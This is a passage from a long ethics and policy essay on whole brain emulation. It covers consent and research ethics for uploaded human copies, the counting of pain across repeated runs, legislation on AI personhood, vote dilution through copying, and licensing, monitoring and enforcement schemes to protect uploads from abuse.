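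Pausing is the best first response, because it stops the suffering and keeps the chance of repair. But the laboratory could then leave the upload on a disk for decades to avoid deciding, and Gizmodo reports that indefinite storage is one of Sandberg's worries. It would help if Daniel had left instructions before the scan, for example to delete any upload that is in constant pain and can't communicate. A damaged upload that seems happy is a harder case. Philosophers have argued for decades about similar patients with dementia, who enjoy their days although they once wrote that they would rather die than live like that. Ronald Dworkin thought the earlier wishes should take priority, and Rebecca Dresser thought the patient's present interests should. Dresser's answer seems better for an upload, since the upload may not be the person who wrote the instructions.

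The number of damaged uploads could be very large. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation research, lists discarding imperfect emulations during model selection among the field's ethical issues. Suppose the scan leaves five settings unknown, such as how quickly synapses recover after use, and the engineers try every combination of ten values for each. They would start 100,000 versions of Daniel. If each ran for a minute, together they would live through about 69 days, most of it with a brain that didn't work properly. Engineers could avoid much of this by fitting the settings on pieces of brain too small to be conscious and checking them against recordings from Daniel's living brain.

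An upload's speed can make its distress hard to notice. If the first upload runs at a thousandth of human speed, a five-second plea for help will take 83 minutes to deliver, and the staff may not recognise it as speech. A very fast upload could wait as long for help as the workers whose owner went home for the weekend. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg asks whether an upload has a right to run in real time so that it can deal with people outside. At least during an experiment, it should have that right whenever it needs to reach someone who can help.

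Sandberg also warns that the operator's powers to copy, edit and delete make uploads vulnerable. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, takes up this warning and calls someone extremely vulnerable if she can get something she needs to flourish from only one other person, who is free to withhold it. An upload never chose to depend on its operator, unlike an airline passenger, who depends on the pilot for her life but chose to board.

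Chomanski still allows that creating one may sometimes be permissible. He imagines a genie who will let a frozen embryo grow into a child with good prospects, but only if a man holds a remote control that can kill the child or change its personality. Accepting the offer would be fine if everybody always acted justly, but monstrous in a world of sadists. A laboratory is somewhere in between, so whether it may start an upload depends partly on what would stop its staff from abusing their power.

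### What the research codes would require

Rules for experiments on human beings already exist. American judges at Nuremberg set out ten conditions in 1947, when they convicted doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 and last revised it in 2024. The Belmont Report (1979), written by a US national commission, bases research ethics on respect for persons, beneficence and justice. All three sets of rules were written for human subjects, but the reasons for them apply to anyone who can be hurt and can understand a question.

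The first condition of the Nuremberg Code is the subject's own voluntary consent. In an experiment on a copy of Ruth, the subject is the copy, so neither the owner of the computer nor the Ruth who sold the licence can consent on its behalf. The Code also forbids experiments that researchers expect to kill or disable someone, except "perhaps" where the researchers are subjects too. A scientist who experiments on a copy of herself might try to use that exception, but only the copy would be at risk.

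Under the Declaration of Helsinki, a representative can sometimes consent for a person who can't, such as a patient in a coma. If the research won't benefit that patient, it must aim to help others like her, be impossible with people who can consent, and carry only minimal risk and burden. A guardian could therefore approve the repair of Daniel's terrified upload, but couldn't volunteer it for a painful drug trial. The Declaration also calls for someone independent to seek consent when the subject depends on the researcher. Every copy depends on whoever controls its computer, so someone outside the laboratory should always ask for consent.

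A copy started in a laboratory can consent to most experiments before they begin, just as it could agree to a job or an edit once it had recovered from waking. But it can't consent beforehand to being started, so an experiment that starts a copy to test, for example, whether a new kind of scan produces a sane mind needs another justification.

The Nuremberg Code lets a subject end an experiment if continuing seems impossible to him. A human volunteer can take off the electrodes and leave, but a copy needs a stop signal that pauses the procedure automatically, without a researcher's approval. The copy should test the signal before the trial begins. Some experiments could take away its ability to use the signal. For example, a copy given a drug that makes people compliant may never ask to stop, so an independent observer also needs the power to stop the trial.

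A laboratory could reset a copy to hide that it had used the signal, just as an operator could reset one to hide that it had refused to let him search its mind. The laboratory should therefore have to report every run, and if a copy stops a run, the laboratory should normally start no more from the same saved state.

The Belmont Report's principle of justice concerns who bears the burdens of research. The report warns against choosing people simply because they are available or easy to manipulate, and a copy on a laboratory's own computer would be both. Once researchers had one cooperative scan, they would be tempted to use it for everything, as researchers do with Acevedo's scan in "Lena".

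### Tuskegee and Montgomery

From 1932, the US Public Health Service studied about 600 Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, about 400 of whom had syphilis. Doctors told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", but wanted to follow the untreated disease until the men died. They called spinal taps for research a "special free treatment", and they withheld penicillin after it became the standard cure in the 1940s. The study ended in 1972, after a whistleblower's story reached the newspapers.

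A laboratory would commit the same wrong as the Tuskegee doctors if it saw that an upload was losing its memory, withheld a repair to track the decline, and told the upload that its daily tests were therapy. It would be deceiving and neglecting someone who trusted it for care. Unlike the doctors, who hadn't given the men syphilis, the laboratory would have created both the patient and the illness, so it would owe the upload treatment even if it had never offered any.

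Between 1845 and 1849, the surgeon J. Marion Sims operated on enslaved women in Montgomery, Alabama. Long labours had left them with fistulas, holes between the bladder and the vagina that made them incontinent. He didn't use anaesthetic, although ether came into use during those years. He operated on one of them, Anarcha, about 30 times before he succeeded. The women's owners gave permission. Sims later wrote that the women were eager for the operations. Some may have been, because the condition was miserable, but we have only his word for it, and they had no legal power to refuse.

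Many possible experiments on copies would repeat a wrong in Sims's work by replacing the subject's permission with an owner's. But Anarcha stood to gain a cure, which is why Sims still has some defenders. A healthy copy in a drug trial would have no such benefit. Anarcha also remembered her earlier operations, whereas a laboratory could reset a copy after every attempt, so that each time the patient would think this was her first. Resetting her would make it easier to operate on her thirty times without making the operations hurt any less.

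### The same hour a thousand times

Suppose a copy of Ruth agrees to a painful trial that lasts one hour. The laboratory saves her state just before the trial, then runs it 1,000 times, resetting her to that state after each run. The laboratory may have caused 1,000 hours of pain, or nearly 42 days, even though no one ever remembers more than an hour of it.

A painful experiment on a digital mind isn't justified just because the mind won't remember it. If a surgeon gave a patient only a drug that paralysed her and another that stopped her from forming memories, she might wake up cheerful, but he would still have tortured her, because she felt the whole operation.

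A better defence is that repeating an identical run adds no pain. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. If Unification is true and extends to runs at different times, 1,000 exact repetitions of a painful hour contain only one hour of pain.

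Bostrom argues for Duplication. Unification implies that making a second copy of a brain in severe pain adds no pain to the world, which is hard to believe. If the universe is infinite, as it may well be, every possible state of a human brain probably occurs somewhere already, so under Unification even a torturer could not cause any new pain. Whether you have experiences would also depend on which states other brains had been in. You might start having experiences at 10:32 tonight because your brain had entered a state that no other brain had ever been in, and lose them two minutes later when it entered one that had already occurred in another galaxy.

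The only defender of Unification that Bostrom could find was the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, with surgeons swapping matching pieces until each brain has moved to the other end. You never seem to jump across during the swap, but afterwards you are on the other side, so he concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about where *you* are, and that there could still be two experiences at every moment, one at each end of the table.

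The number of experiences can also differ from the number of machines. Many computers do each calculation twice and compare the results to catch errors. According to Bostrom, duplicating each small component like this doesn't duplicate the mind, because the two halves keep rejoining and neither can carry on alone. If engineers separated the whole machine into two halves with insulation, so that each could respond to different inputs, there would be two experiences. Imperfect insulation or unreliable chips could even produce a fraction of an experience, meaning a smaller quantity of a pain that feels exactly the same. An ethics committee shouldn't accept the use of unreliable chips as a justification for painful trials.

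Runs that diverge are easier to count. If one copy gets a large dose and another a small one, they soon have different experiences, which count separately even under Unification. The table gives the amount of pain for several versions of Ruth's trial.

| How the laboratory runs the trial | If Duplication is true | If Unification is true |
|---|---|---|
| Once, on a computer that checks each step by doing it twice | 1 hour | 1 hour |
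| 1,000 identical runs | 1,000 hours | 1 hour |
| 1,000 runs that are identical for 30 minutes and then diverge | 1,000 hours | 500.5 hours |
| 1,000 runs that differ almost from the start | 1,000 hours | Almost 1,000 hours |

Most useful experiments belong in the bottom two rows. To keep runs identical, a laboratory would have to isolate them and give each the same list of random numbers, as in Kent's thought experiment. Every run would then have the same result, so the second would teach the researchers almost nothing. They might want to repeat the run to record a different part of the brain, but they could avoid that by recording more the first time.

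Uncertainty about Unification doesn't help the laboratory much. Even if it thinks Unification is 90% likely, the expected amount of pain in 1,000 identical runs is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9 hours

These are subjective hours. In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen notes that digital people might differ dramatically in how they experience time. A laboratory could cut the pain in Ruth's trial to a minute of clock time by running it 60 times faster, but this wouldn't seem to spare her anything. The simulated neurons would still send every pain signal, and Ruth would still have every thought she had in the slower run.

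How the pain is distributed matters as well as the total. It is worse for one person to be in pain for six weeks than for 1,000 people to have a bad hour each, and we let human volunteers agree to short painful tests. The copy's agreement is also better than Ruth's original licence in one respect, because all of the copy's successors go through the trial and so the copy isn't making money by sending other people into it. But she has to know that there will be 1,000 runs, and any of them must be able to stop. If the runs are identical and the first begs to stop after twelve minutes, the laboratory knows that the other 999 will too, and it has no excuse for starting them.

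### Sparing animals and patients

The best argument for experimenting on emulations is that they could replace animals and patients. *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a summary of a talk by Sandberg from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, presents a perfect emulation as the ideal laboratory animal. Researchers kill most laboratory mice at the end of a study, often to examine their tissue, but they could inspect every neuron of an emulated mouse without killing it.

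Copies of people could also make trials much smaller. Suppose a drug raises a memory score by 5 points, while people's scores vary with a standard deviation of 10. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, an ordinary trial needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 5² ≈ 63

patients in each group. With uploads, researchers could branch one willing copy, give the drug to one successor and compare her with the other. The two would start out exactly alike, so differences between people couldn't hide the effect. The researchers would still have to repeat this with different people to find out whether the drug works for anyone but Ruth, but they could use far fewer than 126.

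Replacing an animal with an emulation only helps if the emulation suffers less. By Sandberg's own principle, a researcher should assume that a faithful emulation of a mouse in pain is also in pain. An emulation that resembles the mouse more closely is more useful for pain research but less likely to reduce suffering. Replacing a patient with a copy of a person only moves the risk to another person, who is probably less able to refuse. Researchers would also probably experiment on many animals before any emulation worked.

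So the argument works for experiments that don't need a conscious subject or don't hurt. A laboratory could test whether a drug disturbs the rhythm of an emulated brainstem, follow how an emulated mouse learns a maze, or simulate an operation on an emulation with its pain blocked. But the argument is a poor reason to move experiments that committees now forbid onto a computer.

### Brain organoids and staged approval

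Scientists face a related problem with brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Koplin and Savulescu (2019), in *Moral limits of brain organoid research*, point out that existing rules protect the people who donate the cells. In Australia, for instance, researchers need a donor's informed consent but don't have to consider the organoid's welfare. This makes sense as long as an organoid feels nothing, and the ones they discuss seem unlikely to feel anything. But if one became conscious, the donor's consent wouldn't cover its suffering, just as Ruth's consent doesn't cover the suffering of her copies.

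Koplin and Savulescu propose three levels of protection. An organoid less developed than a fetal brain at 20 weeks counts as ordinary human tissue. More developed organoids might be conscious, so researchers should use as few as possible, use them only if the research can't be done on something without feelings, and cause them severe long-term suffering only for a critically important purpose. If an organoid could develop advanced abilities, perhaps because it is connected to a robot, researchers should also test for those abilities and try to meet the needs that come with them.

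These levels would work quite well for parts of an emulated brain and for emulated animals, but not for a copy of a person. Koplin and Savulescu allow some harmful research because they think even conscious organoids are very unlikely to be persons, with abilities such as autonomy and rationality. A faithful copy of Ruth has these abilities from the moment she wakes. Koplin and Savulescu also suggest choosing or genetically editing organoids so that they can suffer less. That is humane for tissue that never had a richer mental life, but cutting away most of a human copy's mind so that looser rules applied to her would itself be a harm that a committee should prevent.

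Martine Rothblatt, an entrepreneur who calls a person's digital copy a mindclone, wants laboratories to build up to consciousness gradually. In *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, she suggests first developing software that reasons, then emotions that nobody yet feels, then the original person's memories, and finally a "consciousness bridge" that joins them. A review committee would have to approve the bridge, at first for only a small part of the mind and a very short time, much as drug trials begin with a tiny dose. If something went wrong, the laboratory would put the mindclone into a sleep mode.

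Rothblatt relies on Daniel Dennett's view that pain isn't really suffering without a self to feel it, and Dennett thinks most animals have no such self. Anyone who accepts Sandberg's principle for mice will doubt that the emotions in the second stage are harmless. Her stages also suit only a mind that programmers assemble from parts. A scanned brain doesn't come with reasoning, emotion and memory in separate modules, so researchers can't leave the bridge between them until last.

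Her idea of a small first dose is still useful. A laboratory could run Daniel's upload for one second, pause it, and study the recording for signs of pain before running it for ten more. It should continue the same upload each time, if it can, because deleting it and starting a new one would create a series of very short lives instead of the beginning of one person's life.

Rothblatt says a committee or guardian can consent on the mindclone's behalf, as parents do for a newborn, as long as the mindclone's interests come first. That is a reasonable basis for waking a mindclone carefully, but not for hurting one to learn about a drug. She also argues that the original's consent is enough, because the two are one person and the procedure is like plastic surgery outside the body. Even if they are one person, the mindclone must be able to refuse an experiment, just as a copy that really was Ruth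 would keep Ruth's right to resign.

### Experiments that could be justified

Emulating a piece of brain too small to be conscious requires only the donor's permission and ordinary care with the data. Experiments on emulated animals could be acceptable where the same experiment on a live animal would be, if researchers block pain whenever they can and watch for suffering caused by faults in the model.

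Starting the first human upload could be justified, but it is the hardest such case because nobody can ask the upload for consent beforehand. The volunteer should already be dying and should have agreed to the scan without pressure. The method should have worked on animals with complex behaviour, and the first runs should be short and as painless as the laboratory can make them. The laboratory should also have set aside money to care for a damaged upload for as long as necessary. On these terms, the attempt resembles a risky operation to save someone's life. Waking a second upload of the same person just to compare the two would lack that justification, because it wouldn't be an attempt to save anyone.

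Once a copy is awake and understands its situation, it can join the same kinds of studies as other people, including mildly painful ones, if it can stop at any time and go on existing afterwards. That last condition would give laboratories a strong reason to make fewer copies. A laboratory that ran Ruth's trial 1,000 times would have to provide for 1,000 people who may want to go on living, so it would first consider carefully whether ten copies were enough.

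Psychologists sometimes deceive volunteers about the purpose of a test and tell them the truth afterwards. A copy that the laboratory has reset can't learn the truth about a test it no longer remembers. The laboratory should therefore let a deceived copy keep running and tell it what happened. The laboratory also shouldn't hide anything that might have made the copy refuse, such as the pain or the number of runs.

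These conditions should hold even when the stakes are high, such as when 1,000 hours of pain in unwilling copies would lead to a cure for Alzheimer's disease and spare millions of people something much worse. We don't force humans into drug trials that could save many lives, and there is even less reason to force uploads. Because people can be copied, the laboratory needs only one person whose copy, once awake and fully informed, is willing to go ahead, rather than 1,000 volunteers. If it explains the trial honestly and can't find even one, it has probably underestimated how bad the trial would be.

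## What rules could prevent these abuses?

Even if one laboratory experiments on copies only with their consent, a rival may not ask for it unless a law binds both. No current law clearly does. Bans on slavery protect persons, and no legal system seems to have decided whether an upload is a person. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, reports that no court has granted personhood to an AI system. Several American states are now trying to prevent courts from ever doing so.

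### Laws against machine personhood

Idaho passed the first of these laws in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an opinion piece by the head of an advocacy group, adds that Oklahoma's House approved a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 and that bills were pending in five more states in June. None has a sunset clause, which would make the law lapse unless legislators renewed it.

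The sponsors weren't thinking of uploads. Oklahoma's sponsor told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Washington's bill followed a vote in Everett to give the Snohomish River legal rights, and it lists AI alongside weather and astronomical objects. Kalantry read the debates in Idaho and Utah and questioned legislators from both. She found that they think of a person as a genetic human being, with corporations as an exception. Under that definition, an embryo without a brain is a person because it has a human genome, but an upload isn't, even if it has forty years of human memories.

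A court would go by the wording. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which is still a bill, defines AI as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" that produces its outputs by computation. A copy of Ruth is software that learns and solves problems by computation, so she fits the definition. Her lawyer could borrow the distinction between simulation and emulation and argue that she really learns rather than simulating learning. But plenty of AI systems really learn too, and a court would hardly read the bill as excluding them.

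Ohio's bill would do worse than deny the copy rights. Everything she earned would belong to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating her, and she couldn't marry. Owners would have to keep proper control of any system whose outputs could affect people's property, as tax returns do, so a company that let her move to another host might be negligent. The bill also declares AI systems nonsentient for all purposes under state law, so a judge who heard that an operator was torturing her would have to assume she felt nothing. Two critics object in *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing future* (News From The States) that the bill rules on a question of metaphysics.

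Idaho's law is harder to apply. Ruth's intelligence arguably isn't artificial, because nobody designed it. But the law also denies personhood to inanimate objects, and a court might count the computer as one. These laws would probably cover an uploaded human, though nobody can be sure until a court decides.

The sponsors have one good reason for the bans, which is that a company shouldn't be able to blame its software for an accident. An article in The Regulatory Review suggests keeping the bans but making them expire after ten years, or starting a review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. For uploads, legislators could more simply exempt any system made by scanning a human brain. The exemption would have no effect today, because no such system exists.

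### Personhood from the first run

The opposite approach is to make every upload a full legal person from the moment it first runs. Kalantry favours a more limited theory by the legal scholar Jessica Berg. For Berg, a natural person is biologically human and born alive. Anything else can at most be a juridical person, like a corporation, and it qualifies if it has interests that matter morally or if recognising it is useful to society. An upload that can suffer would qualify, but its rights mustn't infringe those of natural persons, so a copy of Ruth might lose every dispute with the original Ruth.

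Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, give two principles that support equal treatment. The first is that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. The second is that this holds however they came into existence. Shulman and Bostrom still allow the law to treat such beings differently where they differ in something relevant, such as how fast they can reproduce.

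If copies had full legal personhood, ordinary police and courts would enforce it. A company would need a copy's agreement to employ her, editing her against her will would be assault, and a thief who started a copy to ask her for passwords would be guilty of false imprisonment. In principle, this would deal with all three practices, although a copy could still be pressured into agreeing to an edit.

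Treating each copy as an adult citizen would first create problems for developers. The engineers who tried 100,000 settings for Daniel's upload would have made 100,000 legal persons, most of them damaged, and couldn't permanently switch off any of them. The copies could also vote and claim benefits, under rules written for people who take years to grow up.

### A hundred thousand votes for £100,000

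Suppose a copy costs £1 an hour to run and needs an hour to vote. Someone who starts 100,000 copies of a loyal supporter on election day gets 100,000 votes for £100,000. He doesn't have to bribe the copies, because they sincerely agree with him. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds.

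Equal benefits reward copying in the same way. Say a town shares £10 million equally among 1,000 residents, who get £10,000 each. If one resident starts 99 copies of herself, there are 1,099 claimants and each gets about £9,100. She and her copies collect about £910,000, while everyone else loses about £900. If all the residents do the same, there are 100,000 claimants with £100 each. The biological residents will probably starve first, because digital minds are likely to need less. Shulman and Bostrom point out that sharing the money according to how much good it does would be even harder on humans, since the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

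They test any remedy by asking whether we would accept it for humans who had the same ability. If people could make a baby every few minutes by tipping garden waste into a reactor, we would surely restrict it, perhaps by setting quotas or making parents put up a bond to cover the child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make them share their vote with the duplicates. *3. Uploading*, a forum post, proposes more broadly that each original should have one vote, one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth to divide among all the copies.

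Dividing one vote among a person's copies removes the incentive to copy oneself for extra votes. But a copy that has lived apart from Ruth for twenty years would still have a hundredth of a vote, and a thief who started 99 copies of Ruth would shrink her own vote to 1%. It seems fairer to make each copy wait 18 calendar years for a full vote, as children do. That wait would make copying useless for winning the next election, just as having children is.

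Votes could be divided among copies of a person, but moral worth and the right not to be tortured can't be. A copy with 99 siblings feels a toothache just as much as she would if she were the only one. The problem with giving every copy a vote is therefore a good reason to separate political rights from protection against abuse, but not to withhold that protection.

Bostrom and Shulman also propose that nobody should put a mind to work without its informed consent if the mind is able to consent. They don't think consent is enough, because one unusually compliant person could copy himself into an enormous underclass. They also want creators to avoid making a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of having been created. They offer these propositions tentatively. A forum reply, *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, calls them too conservative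 and anthropomorphic, like an adaptation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world where its basic categories no longer fit. Anthropomorphism is mostly a strength in rules for uploads, who start out human. But the criticism is right about voting, because the Declaration relies on people being easy to count.

### A shorter list of rights

Lawmakers could protect uploads without recognising them as persons, much as cruelty laws protect dogs. A short list of rules would forbid anyone to own or torture an upload, allow the upload to refuse work and move to another host, and require whoever starts it to pay for running it to a minimum standard. These rules would in effect make the most important clauses of the sample licence compulsory. An inspectorate would enforce the rules, and advocates could sue on an upload's behalf.

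The minimum standard has the most obvious cost. Suppose it is a tenth of human speed, at 10p an hour, or £876 a year. To pay that indefinitely from a fund that earns 3% after inflation, an operator has to set aside

£876 / 0.03 = £29,200

for each copy he starts. Someone who wants an accountant for an afternoon will find it much cheaper to hire a human, so the rule would end a lot of harmless work along with the careless copying. The details matter too. If the operator gets the money back when a copy chooses deletion, he gains £29,200 by talking her into it. It should go into a common fund for other copies instead.

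These rights would stop companies from relying on the original's consent alone and from experimenting on unwilling copies. They would do much less about task-specialisation, since a copy who has come to adore her employer won't refuse anything or leave. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an earlier saved state of a mind could review a modification's effects and approve or veto it. A copy of Ruth from before the edit might spend a day with the edited one and decide whether she would want to become like that. The decision would then not depend on the edited copy, who is bound to be pleased. But the edited copy is also a person, and a veto shouldn't end her life, so the earlier Ruth could fairly veto only further uses of the edit.

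### Licensing the operators

A government could also forbid anyone to run uploads without a permit. The United Kingdom has licensed embryo research and most fertility clinics this way since 1991, through an authority that inspects them and can withdraw their licences. An upload regulator could require permit holders to follow rules about editing and experiments, and a company that hid its resets would risk its whole business. The regulator would do little to stop someone with a stolen scan, who wouldn't apply for a permit.

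Chomanski thinks that this kind of regulation requires officials to vet the people who create emulations, monitor them and punish those who abuse their power. He doubts that officials would do any of this well. If we can't trust scientists with so much power over someone else, we have no better reason to trust the people who monitor them. He also borrows an objection to licensing parents, that interest groups would take over the licensing board. That danger is surely greater when a permit lets a company create its own workforce. He is equally sceptical of Sandberg's proposal that uploads should own the hardware they run on, because the same imperfect officials would have to protect their ownership.

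His evidence on monitoring comes from child protection, where several studies found that mandatory reporting and official investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. This is discouraging for Bostrom and Shulman, who think digital minds may need something similar. Child protection services may still be useful, however, because their existence may deter parents who are never investigated, and comparing one investigated family with another can't measure that.

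Chomanski also considers relying on voters to overturn bad policies. He worries that most voters know little even about policies that affect them, and would be unlikely to study how emulations are treated.

### A ban until 2050

To keep such minds from being created for now, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it (*Artificial Suffering*, 2021). He argues that we have no good theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that would apply to a machine, so we can't calculate the risk of what he calls an explosion of suffering. He considers it unethical to run an incalculable risk of that size. In his view, evolution has already caused one such explosion, in animals. At most a few million people would be responsible for the next, and their victims might outnumber humanity. An earlier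 version of the proposal, in *Should we fear* (2018), urged politicians to learn the difference between artificial intelligence and artificial consciousness.

Metzinger also wants funding for research that would show whether to lift the ban early or extend it. He thinks all suffering requires four conditions, including consciousness and a conscious model of oneself. On his view, a machine couldn't suffer if engineers could block any one of them. That might help someone who designs a mind from scratch and can leave out the self-model, but it doesn't help with a faithful copy of Ruth, because the copy would have the same self-model she has.

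*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) replies that his argument is unsound as it stands and rests on a category error common in discussions of AI. This objection is harder to defend for uploads than for AI in general, because people who build an emulation are trying to reproduce a mind that certainly can suffer.

A ban would prevent all three practices if everyone obeyed it. Governments would have to agree on it by treaty, and funding bodies could enforce much of it by refusing grants. Patients who might have benefited from the research would lose out, as would dying people for whom an upload is the only hope of surviving. Chomanski adds that a ban could leave the field to black markets and the least scrupulous people in them.

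The ban's end date is also a problem. If a human upload is still a few decades away, the ban could expire just as it started to matter. In the meantime, it might stop work on modelling the fruit fly, depending on whether one thinks such a model could be conscious. Metzinger himself concedes that the research we need to prevent artificial suffering may be the first to produce it.

### Letting copies choose their protectors

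Chomanski's own solution is competition. He thinks a person is less vulnerable when she can get what she needs from more independent suppliers. Uploads could earn wages and pay a firm to protect them, and a firm that neglected its customers would lose them to a rival. Rivals would also have a reason to look for mistreated uploads as potential customers. Uploads might also choose their citizenship, so countries would have to compete for their taxes by treating them well.

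Even poor uploads could probably afford this. Suppose copies cost £1 an hour to run and earn 10% more than that, the sort of wage Hanson expects. If each spent a fifth of the 10p surplus on protection, 1,000 copies would raise £20 an hour. That would pay for one human inspector, or for about 18 uploaded ones at £1.10 an hour each, which is one for every 55 copies.

The plan's weakness is that an operator chooses where to start a copy before the copy can choose anything, and he'll be tempted to pick the country with the fewest rules. Shipowners already do something like this. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage, mostly for owners based elsewhere. Competition between countries should raise standards if uploads can move freely, but it will lower them if only operators can. A copy also can't move at all without its operator's network.

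Countries might even agree to return runaway uploads. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, officials in the American free states had to help return people who had escaped from the slave states. So competition depends on at least one common rule, that any upload may leave, and on someone to enforce it. Chomanski calls his proposals schematic and doesn't claim to have settled such details.

Shipping also offers a model for a partial remedy. Under the Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, countries can inspect the crew's conditions on a foreign ship in their ports, whatever flag it flies. Countries that buy work from uploads could likewise refuse any that doesn't come from a host they have approved. They could do this even if the upload itself never enters the country, because its work, such as a completed tax return, has to be delivered there.

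Emulated animals can't hire a protector or apply for citizenship, so Chomanski suggests letting people sue on their behalf and keep some of the damages. This would pay people to find abuse, but it would also give them a reason to hope for more of it. He thinks insurers might counter that incentive, since they would lose money on every successful suit and would want laboratories to treat the animals well.

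### An unfinished framework from the field

Researchers could also adopt their own rules before any government acts. Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), the foundation's December newsletter, describes an ethics framework for whole brain emulation that is still in development. The foundation began the work partly because it had seen AI developers consider ethics only after releasing their products. The framework is meant to cover researchers' responsibilities over time, fair access and informed consent for patients, the technology's possible outcomes, and its effects on society. Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics of Whole Brain Emulation*, the web page of its ethics department, offers a reading list, events and a form for registering ethical concerns, but does not include the framework's text.

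The emphasis on patients suits Daniel, who hopes to survive as an upload. A copy that somebody starts for the tax season isn't a patient, and would presumably be covered under "effects on society". Even a good framework would bind only the people who adopted it. Research codes for human subjects became much more effective when governments made them a condition of funding, and governments could do the same with a framework for uploads.

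### Enforcement, step by step

The first rule would require anyone who scans a brain to report the scan to a public registry. The registry would store a fingerprint of the file, a short string of digits that software computes from the entire file. Nobody can rebuild a scan from its fingerprint, so the registry wouldn't hold anything worth stealing. But changing a single synapse produces a different fingerprint. The registry could instead store a rough description of the wiring that would still match after small changes, but this would reveal something about the person.

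Next, inspectors would compare what an operator's computers could run with what he admits to running. If the computers can run ten copies at human speed, they can provide 240 hours of running time a day. If his records account for only 90, he has to explain the other 150. Electricity bills would help to check his answer. This should work best in the early years, when an upload may need a supercomputer and inspectors will have few sites to watch. Slavery will also be most tempting then, because wages will be high.

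A chip in each computer would log every start, pause, reset, edit and deletion, along with the speed of each copy. Each entry would contain a fingerprint of the one before it, and the chip would send every entry to an outside body, which could detect if anyone later removed one. The log would reveal a reset that the copy herself couldn't remember.

An outside advocate would use the log to decide which copies to visit and when, so that the company couldn't present only its most contented ones. The copy should be able to dismiss the advocate and pick another. A private line between them is hard to arrange, because an operator who can read a copy's entire state can read any password she shares with her advocate and use it to impersonate the advocate. The line will be private only if the operator can't open the hardware, or at least can't do so without leaving evidence.

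Stolen scans could be traced if each authorised holder's file had its own pattern of hidden marks, made in digits too fine to affect the mind. Seven marks with two settings each would distinguish 128 holders, more than enough for the 80 in "Lena". If a copy leaked, the pattern would identify the source. Two holders who compared their files could find and scramble the marks, however, so the files would need many more than seven. Tracing can't recover the copies, but it could lead to a serious charge. Bostrom and Shulman argue that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking.

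An operator who wants to evade these measures can encrypt his files and programs, use private hardware that nobody knows about, or move to a foreign host. Sending a one-petabyte scan abroad at 100 gigabits a second would take about 22 hours.

| Measure | Encryption | Private hardware | Foreign hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering scans | Inspectors can't match a file they can't read to its fingerprint. | The thief never reports the scan. | The host country may not have a registry. |
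| Auditing computers | Inspectors can see that a machine is busy but not what it is running. | Inspectors don't know the machine exists. | Inspectors have no right to enter. |
| Logging copies and edits | An operator can disguise an edit as ordinary computation. | The owner uses computers without the chip. | A dishonest host can sell false logs. |
| Outside advocate | The advocate can't find a copy hidden in an encrypted program. | The copy has no line out. | Local courts may refuse to hear the advocate. |
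| Tracing stolen scans | Investigators can't read the marks. | The thief never shares the file, so nobody sees it. | Local police may refuse to seize it. |

Sandberg also suggested running uploads in encrypted form, which might stop whoever runs the computer from reading or changing the mind on it. Cryptographers can already calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, but usually thousands of times more slowly. At 10,000 times slower, an upload that would otherwise run at human speed would need nearly 14 months to live through an hour. If the method becomes fast enough, it will make an upload that holds its own key much safer, but it will also make an upload almost impossible to find if its captor holds the key.

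Heavy penalties can make up for some of the abuses that go undetected, at least with companies. While wages are high, an owner who uses slaves might save £24 an hour on each copy, or £4.8 million a year on 100 copies working 2,000 hours each. If he has a 5% chance of being caught in any year, the fine must exceed £96 million to make slavery unprofitable. Once wages have fallen and he saves only 10p an hour, the threshold falls to £400,000. Fines don't deter people who have no assets or who enjoy cruelty, so the law would need prison sentences as well.

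### What may an inspector see?

Bostrom and Shulman want society to be able to govern any hardware that can house digital minds, including by monitoring private computers. If ordinary laptops can one day run uploads, that monitoring would extend to every laptop. Uploads have reason to object too, because an inspector who reads a copy's whole mind to check that nobody is hurting her also learns whom she loves and what her clients told her in confidence. Searching her mind without her consent is itself one of the abuses that inspections are meant to prevent.

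Most checks don't require reading a copy's mind. The log records resets and edits without exposing her thoughts, and an advocate can ask her how she is. Reading her mind should be a last resort, for a copy who can't communicate or who seems to have lost the ability to complain, and a court should have to approve it.

For searches that need full access, Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector that forgets what it saw, like the treaty inspectors Shulman had imagined earlier. It would report only whether it had found a crime, and its source code could be public so that everyone could check how it worked. This would limit what gets out, but an inspector that has forgotten the evidence can't explain it in court, so an accused operator would have trouble challenging a false report. If the inspector is a person, it also has to agree to lose those memories, for the same reasons as any other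 copy that faces a reset.

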